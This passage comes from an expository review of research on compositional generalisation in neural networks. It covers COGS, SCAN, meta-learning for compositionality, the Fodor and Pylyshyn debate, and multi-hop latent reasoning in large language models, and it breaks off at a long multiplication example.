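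COGS is harder to judge because only some of its cases are fair by this standard. "The hedgehog" and "the baby" have logical formulas of the same shape, so it is fair to test a network on a hedgehog in a new role. "The cake on the table" has a formula of a different shape. If training never showed such a phrase as a subject, the lookup learner has no entry for it, so the structural cases in COGS are unfair. *ReCOGS* (2023), which revises the test set, raises the question of when such a test implicitly contradicts its own training data. If every phrase like "the cake on the table" is an object in training, a learner might reasonably conclude that such phrases can't be subjects. Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025 and called this test ill-posed.

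Moisio and colleagues disagree, pointing out that Geiger and colleagues define a property *sufficient* for fairness but then describe it as a minimal requirement. They also argue that people easily understand sentence subjects with a structure they have never seen, and give a 32-word subject about a hedgehog's evening as an example. Kim and Linzen likewise chose generalisations that people can make. But this comparison favours people, because anyone reading English has already seen thousands of long and varied subjects, while the COGS networks were trained from scratch.

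Some learners solve the structural cases from the same data, which is better evidence. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) attributes such successes to parsers that work with sentence structure, whereas lexical generalisation only requires filling fixed templates. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) notes that all earlier methods with high accuracy on the nesting cases used trees, but concludes that trees matter less than this suggests. The examples can therefore be enough to solve a structural case if the learner makes the right assumptions. Geiger and colleagues' lookup learner assumes almost nothing beyond the tree, so their standard is safe but stricter than necessary.

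### Treating different positions as the same

In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) work out which assumptions COGS requires, without training a network. They give each word an address, the chain of grammatical relations leading to it from the main verb. In "A hedgehog ate the cake on the table", "hedgehog" has the address *agent*, "cake" has *theme*, and "table" has *theme.on*. A sentence is then a functor from addresses to words. The address *theme.on* extends *theme*, and the functor maps this link to the link between "cake" and "table".

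The training set determines which words have appeared at each address. Suppose the agents are {hedgehog, baby} and the themes are {cake, baby}. The test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" puts "hedgehog" at an address where it has never appeared. Now merge *agent* and *theme* into one position, *argument*. The merged position should accept every word that either original position accepted, and nothing more, which gives {hedgehog, baby, cake}. This smallest extension is a left Kan extension. If σ is the merger and R(a) is the set of words seen at address a, then

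(Lan_σ R)(σ(a)) = the union of R(a′) over all addresses a′ with σ(a′) = σ(a).

The word "hedgehog" may now be a theme. A more cautious alternative, the right Kan extension, keeps only the words seen at all the merged addresses, which here leaves only "baby".

In their analysis, the training data cover a test sentence if two conditions hold after merging: its pattern of positions occurred in training, and each of its words is allowed where it stands. The table shows how the covered share of the 21 COGS cases grows as Maeda and colleagues merge more:

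| What they merge | Share covered | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | familiar verbs in a new construction, such as passive to active |
| Addresses that end in the same relation | 0.34 | clauses nested more deeply |
| Also agent, theme and recipient | 0.69 | familiar nouns in new roles |
| Also words of the same class | 0.96 | words that training showed only in isolation |

The exception is sentences with long chains of prepositional phrases, such as "the ball in the bottle on the box", which reach only 22% because their patterns of positions never occurred in training. Treating "in", "on" and "beside" as a single relation, along with other broad mergers, raises the share to 98.5%. Maeda and colleagues reject this as too coarse because it leaves only two sentence patterns in the whole training set, and so risks allowing ungrammatical or meaningless sentences.

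More merging can only increase coverage. If every word belonged to one class, "hedgehog" could be a verb. The percentage of sentences covered therefore can't show which merger is right, and Maeda and colleagues chose the mergers by hand. Coverage also means only that a sentence is allowed, not that it is interpreted correctly. Still, the analysis separates failures due to missing training examples from failures to make a merger that the examples allow. Kim and Linzen's Transformer failed in the second way on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". It got none of them right, although the data cover 92% of them once agents and themes merge.

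### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues propose that a network learns such a merger when it sees many different structures used in the same way. They define the type diversity of a kind of expression as the number of ways it is built in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built in one way, and "a cat on a mat" is built in another. Adding nouns increases the diversity of nouns but not of noun phrases. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, which could explain why its lexical cases are easier than its structural ones.

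To test this, they generated new training sets with Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars that can produce both a sentence and its logical formula. The test still used phrases like "the cake on the table" as subjects, although they appeared only as objects in training. Each row of the table includes all the additions above it, and each accuracy is an average over 12 networks.

| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
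|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only more sentences | Mary saw a cat on a mat | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3% |
| Two invented structures | the dog a2 a deck | 92.4% |

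The extra sentences in the first row make its training set as large as the largest one, so size alone doesn't explain the gains. Adding verb tenses doesn't make the noun phrases more diverse, and the gain of four points is well within the variation between networks. The cause of the last gain is less clear, because "The dog a2 a deck" differs from "the dog on a deck" only in its nonsense word and the label in its formula. Similarity to the test phrase may therefore have helped as much as diversity.

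*ReCOGS* instead attributes much of the trouble to incidental details of the formulas. COGS numbers variables by word position and has modifiers only in objects, so low-numbered variables never have one. Adding participle phrases to both subjects and objects helped in the *ReCOGS* experiments, supposedly by breaking this pattern. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment with participle phrases only in subjects, which breaks the pattern just as well. Accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases appeared in both positions. In Maeda and colleagues' terms, a structure that appears in both positions is evidence for merging the two positions. The details of the formulas still matter somewhat, and *ReCOGS* shows that changing word order and variable numbers can raise accuracy to about 20%.

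The SCAN experiments compare lexical and structural generalisation more directly. Moisio and colleagues made 120 variants of SCAN with three levels of structure: verbs, verb phrases and whole commands. At each level they held out one item, such as "jump" or the "opposite" pattern, so that it appeared in only one simple training example. They also added different numbers of invented items. In one variant, for example, "walk avaa left" means turn left, walk, turn left, turn left. Nearly all the variants were about the same size, and they trained 14 networks on each.

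Accuracy on the held-out item rose from 0–3% with little diversity to 60–90% with a lot. The rise was similar at all three levels, so structural generalisation wasn't inherently harder for these Transformers. Diversity at the wrong level could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because the training set's size was fixed, which left fewer examples of each item.

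Diversity still left some structures unsolved. On SLOG, a successor to COGS that concentrates on structural generalisation, the additions and some changes to the formulas raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one nesting case rose from nearly zero to around 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

### Compound divergence

These results conflict with a popular way of measuring how hard a test is. Keysers and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a good test of compositional generalisation uses the same parts as the training data but combines them differently. Their atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of the parts differ between training and test, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their compound divergence does the same for combinations of parts.

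If a learner trains on reverse-then-double and drop-then-sum and is tested on reverse-then-drop and double-then-sum, each of the four steps occurs once in training and once in the test, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1.

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as compound divergence rose. In the SCAN variants, Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Both findings can be right because the studies increased divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues mostly moved the test further from the training data. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and added invented items to the training set, which made it less like the test but gave the network more evidence about how the items behave. Higher compound divergence can therefore mean that a test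 demands more generalisation or that the training data support it better, so it doesn't measure difficulty on its own.

### More data and bigger networks

Larger training sets usually contain more varied examples, so scaling up might provide the necessary coverage without anyone planning it. *-CFQ* (2020), an early study of questions about facts in a database, reports that more training data kept reducing errors but that compositional generalisation remained difficult at every training set size.

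*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports more encouraging results. It uses the kind of teacher network that Schug and colleagues designed, in which each task mixes a few modules from a larger set. The students are fully connected networks with no modules of their own. They receive an input and a task description, and are tested on tasks they never trained on. Performance on new tasks improved with more training tasks and with larger networks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks accounted for 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a list of amounts, a sentence or a few worked examples.

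There is a theoretical reason to expect this. The number of neurons a network needs to memorise every task grows exponentially with the number of modules, but the paper proves that a network can approximate the general solution with a number that grows only linearly. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

Scaling works only if the training tasks include every module and link the modules together. Schug and colleagues set the same conditions for students built like the teacher. The new proof shows that any learner needs these links, because without them two different teachers can produce identical training data. In the experiments, making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare noticeably reduced performance. Nobody knows the modules for real data, so these conditions can't be checked there.

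### Swapping fragments

What a set of examples covers also depends on how the learner uses them. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define what a learner can generalise to if it only swaps fragments that have behaved alike in the same contexts. They called this the coverage principle in an earlier version of the paper.

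For example, reversing [1, 2, 3] and dropping the first number of [5, 3, 2, 1] both give [3, 2, 1]. Even without working out this intermediate list, a learner could notice that both beginnings lead to 6 when *sum* follows. If it has also seen that "drop [5, 3, 2, 1], then double" gives [6, 4, 2], it can swap the beginnings and answer "reverse [1, 2, 3], then double". The coverage of a training set is everything that such swaps can reach. A stricter version, k-coverage, allows a swap only if the swapped parts share at least k contexts.

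Chang and colleagues tested Transformers on tasks that allow almost no other method. The network sees three symbols. A random table turns the first two into a hidden fourth symbol, and another random table combines that symbol with the third to give the answer. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, swaps supported by a single shared context could reach every test question that combined known table entries, but in practice one context wasn't enough. With 10,000 examples, accuracy improved much sooner on questions with more supporting contexts and stayed at chance, about 2%, on questions that swaps couldn't reach.

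They also worked out how much data a swapping learner needs to answer all such questions. For n symbols, the number of examples grows roughly as

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

When k is 2, c is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change this rate. With 50 symbols, the Transformer went abruptly from failure to success at about 20,000 examples, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of known table entries.

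Training the network to write out the intermediate symbols greatly reduced the data required. For a three-step version of the task, c fell from 2.58 to 1.76. This helped less when the final step also used an early symbol directly. Two beginnings with the same intermediate result are then no longer interchangeable, and the network didn't learn a single representation of that result.

Chang and colleagues chose random tables to rule out other ways of generalising, so their experiments don't show that Transformers mostly generalise by swapping. They name two other ways that matter in ordinary tasks. A learner can use general properties of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or it can reuse one operation in several positions. For example, *double* does the same thing wherever it occurs in a recipe, whereas the random tables were different at each step.

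### When a new combination isn't new

A test can also overstate a learner's ability if its combinations are new only in form. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on chains of string operations such as sorting, shifting every letter by one, and finding the most frequent letter. "Direct" models trained only on final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write the intermediate results.

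Some chains are equivalent. Sorting before or after finding the most frequent letter gives the same result, because that result is a single letter. On six-step chains, direct models got roughly 80% right when every test chain had an equivalent in the training set, and almost none right when no test chain did. On chains of random letter substitutions, which had no equivalents, direct models scored zero even with two steps, while step-by-step models stayed nearly perfect.

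Direct models had apparently learned whole procedures and recognised them when they were described differently. The effect also appeared when Llama 3, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters, predicted the output of programs. Further training on other programs for the same functions improved its accuracy substantially, while training on programs for different functions barely helped.

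Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a test combination should count as new only if it computes something that no training combination does. Another difficulty is that the test combinations may have appeared in a pretrained model's original training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. To avoid it, they give the model all the examples, ask for a program that reproduces them, and score the program on correctness and on how compactly it uses the parts.

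Pruthi and colleagues also varied the positions in which operations occurred. When an operation appeared mostly early in training chains and mostly late in test chains, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, and fell further as the mismatch grew. Step-by-step models were less affected, but they also did poorly on chains much longer or shorter than those in training.

### Which recipes settle the rest?

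How many list recipes a learner must practise depends on what it assumes. Suppose it uses one procedure for each word and already knows that lists pass from step to step. Then four recipes, each practised on enough lists, determine all four procedures: reverse, reverse-then-double, reverse-then-drop and reverse-then-sum. The one-step recipe determines *reverse* and rules out the learner that flips signs. Because every list is the reverse of some list, the two-step recipes then determine what *double*, *drop* and *sum* do to every possible list. Together, the four procedures determine the results of all 36 three-step recipes and all longer ones.

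Starting with *double* would work less well. If the lists contain whole numbers, doubling gives only even numbers, so a *sum* that fails on odd numbers would still fit the examples. The two-step recipes must therefore cover the values that later steps will receive, as well as the words.

A learner that uses a separate procedure for each word in each position needs different examples, because one- and two-step recipes have no third step for it to learn from. Eight three-step recipes are enough if it encodes an intermediate list in the same way whichever step produced it. They are reverse–reverse–reverse and the seven recipes that change just one of its steps. These cover all three first steps, all three second steps and all four third steps, and the shared steps link the recipes.

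A learner that knows only whole procedures gains much less from practising short recipes. Even after practising every one- and two-step recipe, it can answer only the ten of the 36 three-step recipes that are equivalent to a shorter one. For instance, reverse–reverse–drop is the same as drop, and drop–reverse–sum is the same as drop–sum, because reversing a list doesn't change its total. The learner's score on a three-step test could therefore be anywhere from zero to full marks, depending on how many of the test recipes are among these ten.

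## Learning to compose by practice on many small grammars

A designer can build in only some of the assumptions that let a learner generalise from a few recipes. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to instil such assumptions by practice. They trained an ordinary Transformer on 100,000 small languages, each with its own word meanings, so that it would get better at working out a new language from a few examples. They call the method meta-learning (learning how to learn) for compositionality, or MLC.

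Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, explain why practising on many small grammars might help. Ordinary training rewards a network for getting its training examples right, but not for combining old parts in new ways, and it gives the network no practice at doing so. On this view, the early failures on SCAN reflect how the networks were trained more than what networks can do.

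### A miniature episode

Training consists of episodes. Each has a hidden grammar, 14 study examples that follow the grammar, and ten queries. Here are the study examples of a smaller episode in the same style:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif kiki dax | red green |
| lug kiki wif fep | green green green blue |

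The query is "zup fep kiki dax". A person might reason as follows:

1. In two examples, *fep* triples the colour before it, so "zup fep" is yellow yellow yellow.
2. *Kiki* puts what follows it before what precedes it.
3. The last example shows that *fep* applies before *kiki*. In the other order, *fep* would have tripled "green blue" and produced six colours.
4. The answer is therefore red yellow yellow yellow.

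The network never sees the grammar. It receives the query and all the study examples as one long string, and training adjusts its weights θ to raise

p_θ(correct output | study examples, query).

In the next episode, *dax* might mean "repeat twice" and *fep* might mean "green". Storing word meanings in the weights is therefore useless, and the network has to infer them from the examples each time. After training, the weights stay fixed, so whatever the network learns about a new language exists only in its internal activity while it processes the input.

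A random generator produces the grammars within narrow limits. Every grammar has four colour words and three function words. A function word follows its argument or stands between two arguments, and each argument is either a single word or a string of any length. The function's output repeats and rearranges its arguments, using two to eight pieces. Inputs and outputs have at most eight symbols.

### People and the network

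Lake and Baroni gave 25 people one such language, with 14 study examples that stayed on the screen and ten new queries. People gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the output was longer than any they had studied. When the researchers sampled answers from the network, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer outputs. The network from the best training run got every query right when it gave its single most likely answer. A Transformer of the same design, trained in the usual way on the 14 study examples, got none right.

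The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. One was to translate each word into one colour, as if there were no function words. This accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's.

The network matched people's overall accuracy partly by design. During training, the researchers replaced 20% of the correct answers with human-like mistakes, choosing that share to fit the accuracy they had measured in people. A symbolic model that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers equally well. The experiment shows that a standard network can reach the human level on this task, which critics had doubted, but it doesn't show that people do the task the way the network does.

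MLC also reduced errors on SCAN's composed "jump" commands, from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%, and on the lexical cases of COGS, from 6.08% to 0.87%. In the practice episodes, the researchers shuffled the meanings of words like "jump", "walk" and "left". This gave the network information that the original training sets lack, because exchanging "jump" with "walk", or one noun with another, shows which words behave alike. The researchers decided in advance which words to exchange. Shuffling words did not help the network generalise to new structures, and the error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer action sequences and the three structural cases of COGS.

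Lake and Baroni said that a standard network trained this way should fail on episodes outside the range it has practised. The queries in a new episode can be unlike its study examples, but the episode as a whole has to resemble the practice episodes. The network also can't output a symbol that was missing from its training, and nobody had tested the method on the full complexity of natural language.

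### Inside the practised range

That statement leaves open how the network behaves within its practised range, which Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues examined in November 2026 in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on held-out episodes from the same source as the practice episodes.
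- **Behavioural evidence** comes from changing one thing at a time, such as the length of a query or the form of a rule, and checking whether the network still follows the grammar.
- **Grammar-level evidence** would be an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internal computations, that accounts for its answers.

Willkomm and colleagues collected the first two kinds of evidence. They retrained the MLC Transformer and a recurrent network with a built-in memory for the study examples, and tested three networks that Lake and Baroni released.

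On the standard test of 200 new grammars, the Transformer got 95.2% of the queries right and the recurrent network 87.8%. But few of these grammars were new in structure. If we ignore which word has which meaning, 178 of the 200 use three rule forms that also occur together in the practice episodes. Another 21 combine practised forms in new sets, and only one contains an unpractised form. Easy queries also make up most of the average. When the outermost function could take a whole string on either side, the Transformer's accuracy was 74.0%.

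As the input grew from two words to eight, all within the practised range, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the recurrent network's fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples. At nine words, one more than the longest practised input, the Transformer's accuracy was 16.3%, and from ten words on it was below 1%.

Lake and Baroni's caveat applies to the collapse at nine words. It applies less well to the earlier decline, because some eight-word inputs did appear during practice. They were uncommon, since inputs of two to four words made up 69.3% of the practice queries. A defender of MLC could therefore argue that long queries only weakly resemble the practice queries, and that including more of them in practice would help.

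But length isn't the whole explanation. In one test, the study examples showed a function that reverses its two arguments, like *kiki*, and every query had seven words. The Transformer got 74–78% right when one argument was a single word, but only 36–51% when both were longer, even though the rule was the same.

Adding study examples sometimes lowered accuracy. A Transformer trained with 15 study examples per episode got 88% of new queries right when given 25 examples, but only 41% when given 40. Someone working out rules from examples should not find the task harder with more of them. Giving the model 40 examples makes the input longer than any it saw in training, which probably explains the drop.

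### Right parts, wrong whole

Willkomm and colleagues' most important test uses two rules that are both common during practice. With English words in place of the nonsense words the network saw, "red *after* green" gives green red, and "red *then* green" gives red green. A grammar also needs a rule for which word joins its neighbours first, as arithmetic does for multiplication and addition.

Suppose *then* joins first. In "red *after* green *then* blue *after* yellow", green and blue form a unit, and *after* reverses the order of the units. The correct output is yellow green blue red. The researchers also posed this query in two parts, an inner expression and an outer application:

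1. "Green *then* blue *after* yellow" should give yellow green blue.
2. "Red *after* yellow green blue", which contains the correct result of the inner expression, should give yellow green blue red.

They ran the test in 500 grammars with ten queries each, and repeated it with grammars in which *after* joins first. These are the Transformer's results:

| Query | Joins first | Correct output | Both parts right | Whole right |
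|---|---|---|---|---|
| red *after* green *then* blue *after* yellow | *then* | yellow green blue red | 98.8% | 0% |
| red *then* green *after* blue *then* yellow | *after* | red blue green yellow | 100% | 2.6% |

In the first arrangement, 80.5% of the Transformer's outputs would have been correct if every function word had been *after*. In the example, that output is yellow blue green red.

The usual explanations for such a failure don't apply here. The queries have seven words, which is within the practised length, and the Transformer correctly answered every query of the same length that used *after* three times. The study examples included both two-function mixtures, *after*–*then* and *then*–*after*, and the Transformer reproduced all of them. The researchers checked every grammar that the generator could produce and confirmed that the examples allowed only one answer to each query.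 A released network that had practised only on correct answers failed in the same way, so the human-like mistakes in training weren't the cause.

The network therefore does not meet Duneau's definition of compositional generalisation. If it computed the whole from the parts, as a functor does, it would answer about 99% of the whole queries correctly in the first arrangement.

One mitigating fact is that the network answers each query separately and has nowhere to write down an intermediate result. It handles the outer application when given the inner result, so a program that split the query and fed the answers back would nearly always succeed, although the program would then be doing the composing instead of the network.

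### Substituting symbols and applying rules

These results make sense if the network has learned substitution, or putting new symbols into a familiar structure. Applying a rule also means carrying it out in structures the network never practised on, wherever the rule's conditions hold. The two abilities give the same answers on most of the standard test.

Two further experiments support this reading. In one, Willkomm and colleagues tested the Transformer on rules that paired a known input pattern with a known output pattern in a combination it had not practised. It got 95% right, compared with 96% on practised pairings. In the other, they changed a property that all practised rules shared, for instance by putting the function word first or by giving it three arguments. With the same number of study examples, accuracy ranged from 13% to 45%. Some of these figures reflect trouble with the study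 examples themselves, because in a few conditions the Transformer reproduced only about two thirds of them. But accuracy was also low where it reproduced more than 90%.

In the practice grammars, each colour word stood for a single colour. The researchers then tested the networks on a grammar in which *dax* meant "blue yellow", but showed the word only inside longer phrases. The networks reproduced all the study examples, which together imply that *dax* means "blue yellow", yet they answered the query "dax" with one colour, so no single grammar fits all their responses.

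Goodale and Mascarenhas found a similar pattern in a released MLC network. It could learn a word that repeats its argument two to eight times, the range covered in practice, but not one that repeats it nine times or returns it once. When they retrained the network without any rules whose outputs had length four, it couldn't reliably learn a word that repeats its argument four times, although practice had included three and five.

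We can use the list procedures to test for each ability. Suppose a learner practises on many episodes, with new names for *reverse*, *double*, *drop* and *sum* in each one. The episodes cover every two-step recipe and one three-step recipe, reverse–reverse–reverse. In a new episode, the examples show that *blim* turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1] and *dorp* turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3].

- **Substitution.** Ask for *blim* then *dorp* on [4, 5, 6]. The answer is [5, 4]. A learner that has practised reverse-then-drop under other names only has to fill in the new ones.
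- **Rule application.** Ask for *blim*, *dorp* and *blim* again on [4, 5, 6]. The answer is [4, 5]. A learner that applies "do this, then that" carries on from [5, 4]. One that only substitutes might fall back on the three-step structure it knows, reverse–reverse–reverse, and answer [6, 5, 4].
- **A new kind of rule.** Add a word whose examples show that it leaves every list unchanged. A learner that reads rules from examples will have no trouble, but one that chooses among four familiar procedures will pick a wrong one.

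Both learners can get full marks on the substitution test, so a benchmark made up of such questions can't tell them apart.

Substitution describes how MLC networks behave, and we would also expect that behaviour from Chang and colleagues' work on swapping fragments. No one has yet recovered a whole grammar from inside an MLC network or shown that there isn't one.

### The dispute over Fodor and Pylyshyn

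Lake and Baroni presented MLC as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but whether it succeeds depends on what the challenge was. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma as a prediction that networks will fail at tasks that people solve by composing, and MLC addresses that prediction. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn treated compositionality as a property of mental representations, so good behaviour alone would not show that the challenge had been met.

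*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from largely the same group as the November 2026 study, argues that reliability is the key issue. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbolic systems, so refuting them would take a training method that reliably produces compositional networks, not just one such network. The paper denies that MLC is reliable, citing an episode in which a released network got only 41% of its answers right. The network had confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only study example of "twice" combined the two words and gave six colours, so its meaning wasn't immediately obvious.

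This was the network's worst episode out of 200, and the paper includes no human results for it, so it is weaker evidence than the later experiments. Woydt and colleagues conclude that networks need to propose rules, check them against the examples and correct them, and that this requires symbolic representations. A network that tested its guess against the example would have caught the "twice" error, which is a good argument for checking, but the argument for symbols is less direct.

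One objection from Goodale and Mascarenhas (June 2026) would apply even to a flawless network. They argue that Lake and Baroni don't explain why practice should guarantee systematicity, which is the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for.

Their other objection is that the network makes mistakes. They generated 100 random queries in the language of the human experiment and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when the word that appeared only on its own in the examples meant green, and 16% when that word meant yellow, although the grammar treats the two colours the same way.

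One could defend the network by arguing that people make mistakes too, so it need only be as systematic as they are. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a person who has the underlying ability can still slip on a sentence for many reasons, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about the ability. No test score can meet the challenge if it requires a guarantee. If it requires only human-level behaviour, the network met it on ten queries but failed on others that nobody has given to people.

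### Practice before the experiment

The strongest reply to the critics is that people may also learn to compose through practice. The adults in Lake and Baroni's experiment had no 100,000 practice episodes, so Goodale and Mascarenhas find it natural to suppose that they already think systematically. But those adults had been learning words and following instructions since infancy. In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) develop the hypothesis that people's ability to compose comes from such experience. Slow learning over many tasks (the outer loop) would shape a fast way of learning from a few examples (the inner loop), and composition would emerge from the inner loop. If so, practice could explain why minds are systematic, as an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation.

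Some findings about children fit the idea that composition is learned through practice. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, cite earlier work in which children from about three and a half combined visual functions without explicit training, whereas nine-month-old infants applied only the second of two functions. Irie and Lake caution that this difference between ages could be due to maturation as well as experience. They also know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child gets.

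Zhou and colleagues also ran the closest human test of composing newly learned functions. They showed 117 adults cartoon cars passing through factory units. One unit might add a window to a car without one, and another might paint an existing window. Order matters, because painting does nothing to a car that has no window yet. After seeing nine cars go through each unit, people predicted the effect of a single unit correctly 95.4% of the time. With no practice on pairs, they correctly predicted the effect of two units in a row 86.8% of the time. If errors on each unit were independent, they would get both right 0.954² ≈ 91% of the time, so composing the units lowered accuracy only slightly.

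An MLC Transformer trained on 50,000 episodes that used other functions. On the part of the experiment the researchers kept for comparison, it scored 81.9%, compared with 85.7% for people. However, the queries had only two steps. Willkomm and colleagues' Transformer also did well on mixtures of two functions when the examples showed that mixture, but its performance collapsed with three functions.

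Nobody has tested people on the decisive items, the alternating three-function queries and the rule forms missing from the network's practice. Willkomm and colleagues therefore accept that their results don't refute MLC as a model of human learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and think MLC's proponents should test this. If people also failed, MLC would look like a better model of the mind, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that people are systematic would look weaker. If people succeeded, a defender of MLC would have to show that childhood provides practice that MLC lacks.

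Wider practice might also fix the failure, though Willkomm and colleagues point out that it could instead just move it elsewhere. Adding *after*–*then*–*after* to the practice episodes would probably fix that query, but it would only make one more structure familiar, without showing that the network can derive new ones. The missing length of four in Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiment suggests that a network can fail wherever its practice leaves a gap. More even practice isn't always better either, since a network given equal practice at every length from two to eight struggled to generalise at all.

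A fairer test would let a network practise every combination of up to three functions and then test it on combinations of four, with inputs no longer than those it had practised on. Success would be evidence that practice had taught it the rule, at least for this kind of grammar. If it got the three-function parts right but the four-function whole wrong, practice would only have raised the number of functions at which it fails.

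## How far large language models combine what they know

The Transformer that got both parts of an *after*–*then* query right but the whole query wrong had no way to write down intermediate results. Large language models can usually write out their working before they answer, and engineers can run them inside programs that call them many times. People who disagree about whether these models can combine procedures often have different setups in mind.

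The answer to "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" is radon, because Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86.

If the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, "radon" must come straight after the question. The network has to retrieve the age, hold it in its internal vectors and use it to retrieve the element before it produces any text.

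If the model is allowed to reason in writing, it can first write "Tesla died at 86". That sentence becomes part of its input, so it only has to answer an ordinary question about element 86.

An outside program can also split the question into two one-step questions. It prompts the model for Tesla's age at death, stores the reply, and puts that number into a second prompt for the element with atomic number 86.

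### Silent answers

A model that answers a question correctly without writing out its reasoning may not have combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States because her name and that country often occur together, or because the United States is a good guess. They therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

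Researchers also test models on invented facts, because these can't already have been combined in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A model can therefore learn two facts without being able to combine them in this way, and how it learned them seems to matter.

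On real facts, newer models do much better than older ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, chained ages at death, atomic numbers, prize winners and similar facts into questions on which guessing the likeliest answer would score under 5%:

| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
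| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance when it had to chain four facts, each depending on the one before. The models did better when they had to retrieve several separate facts and add them up. One likely reason is that a network can retrieve separate facts at the same time, but must retrieve dependent facts one after another within a limited number of layers.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it replies. Without them, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. The effect of the numbers makes silent reasoning harder to distinguish from written reasoning, because the extra text helps even though it contains no reasoning steps. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning,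 so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised the scores.

These figures date from January 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Small models, by contrast, can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then adds three sentences, each about another person who shares one of those years. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob shares her birth year, the model has to fill in 1987 for Bob. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. The largest Transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens (word pieces) of unrelated text accompanied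 the facts. The same models did well on standard tests of knowledge.

Greenblatt ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.5, supplying a table of all the possible answers for each step. With the question and tables repeated, the model answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Opus 4.5 is a finished commercial model, while Allen-Zhu's had only been pretrained on text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of later training. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the two-step question but would presumably fail on three steps, and recommends including reasoning examples from early in training.

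### Long multiplication, 2023 and 2026

Writing down the steps doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them correctly. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied this with task graphs, which resemble string diagrams. Each node is a value and each arrow shows which values a step uses. To multiply 7 by 49, for example:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, and 7 by 4 to get 28.
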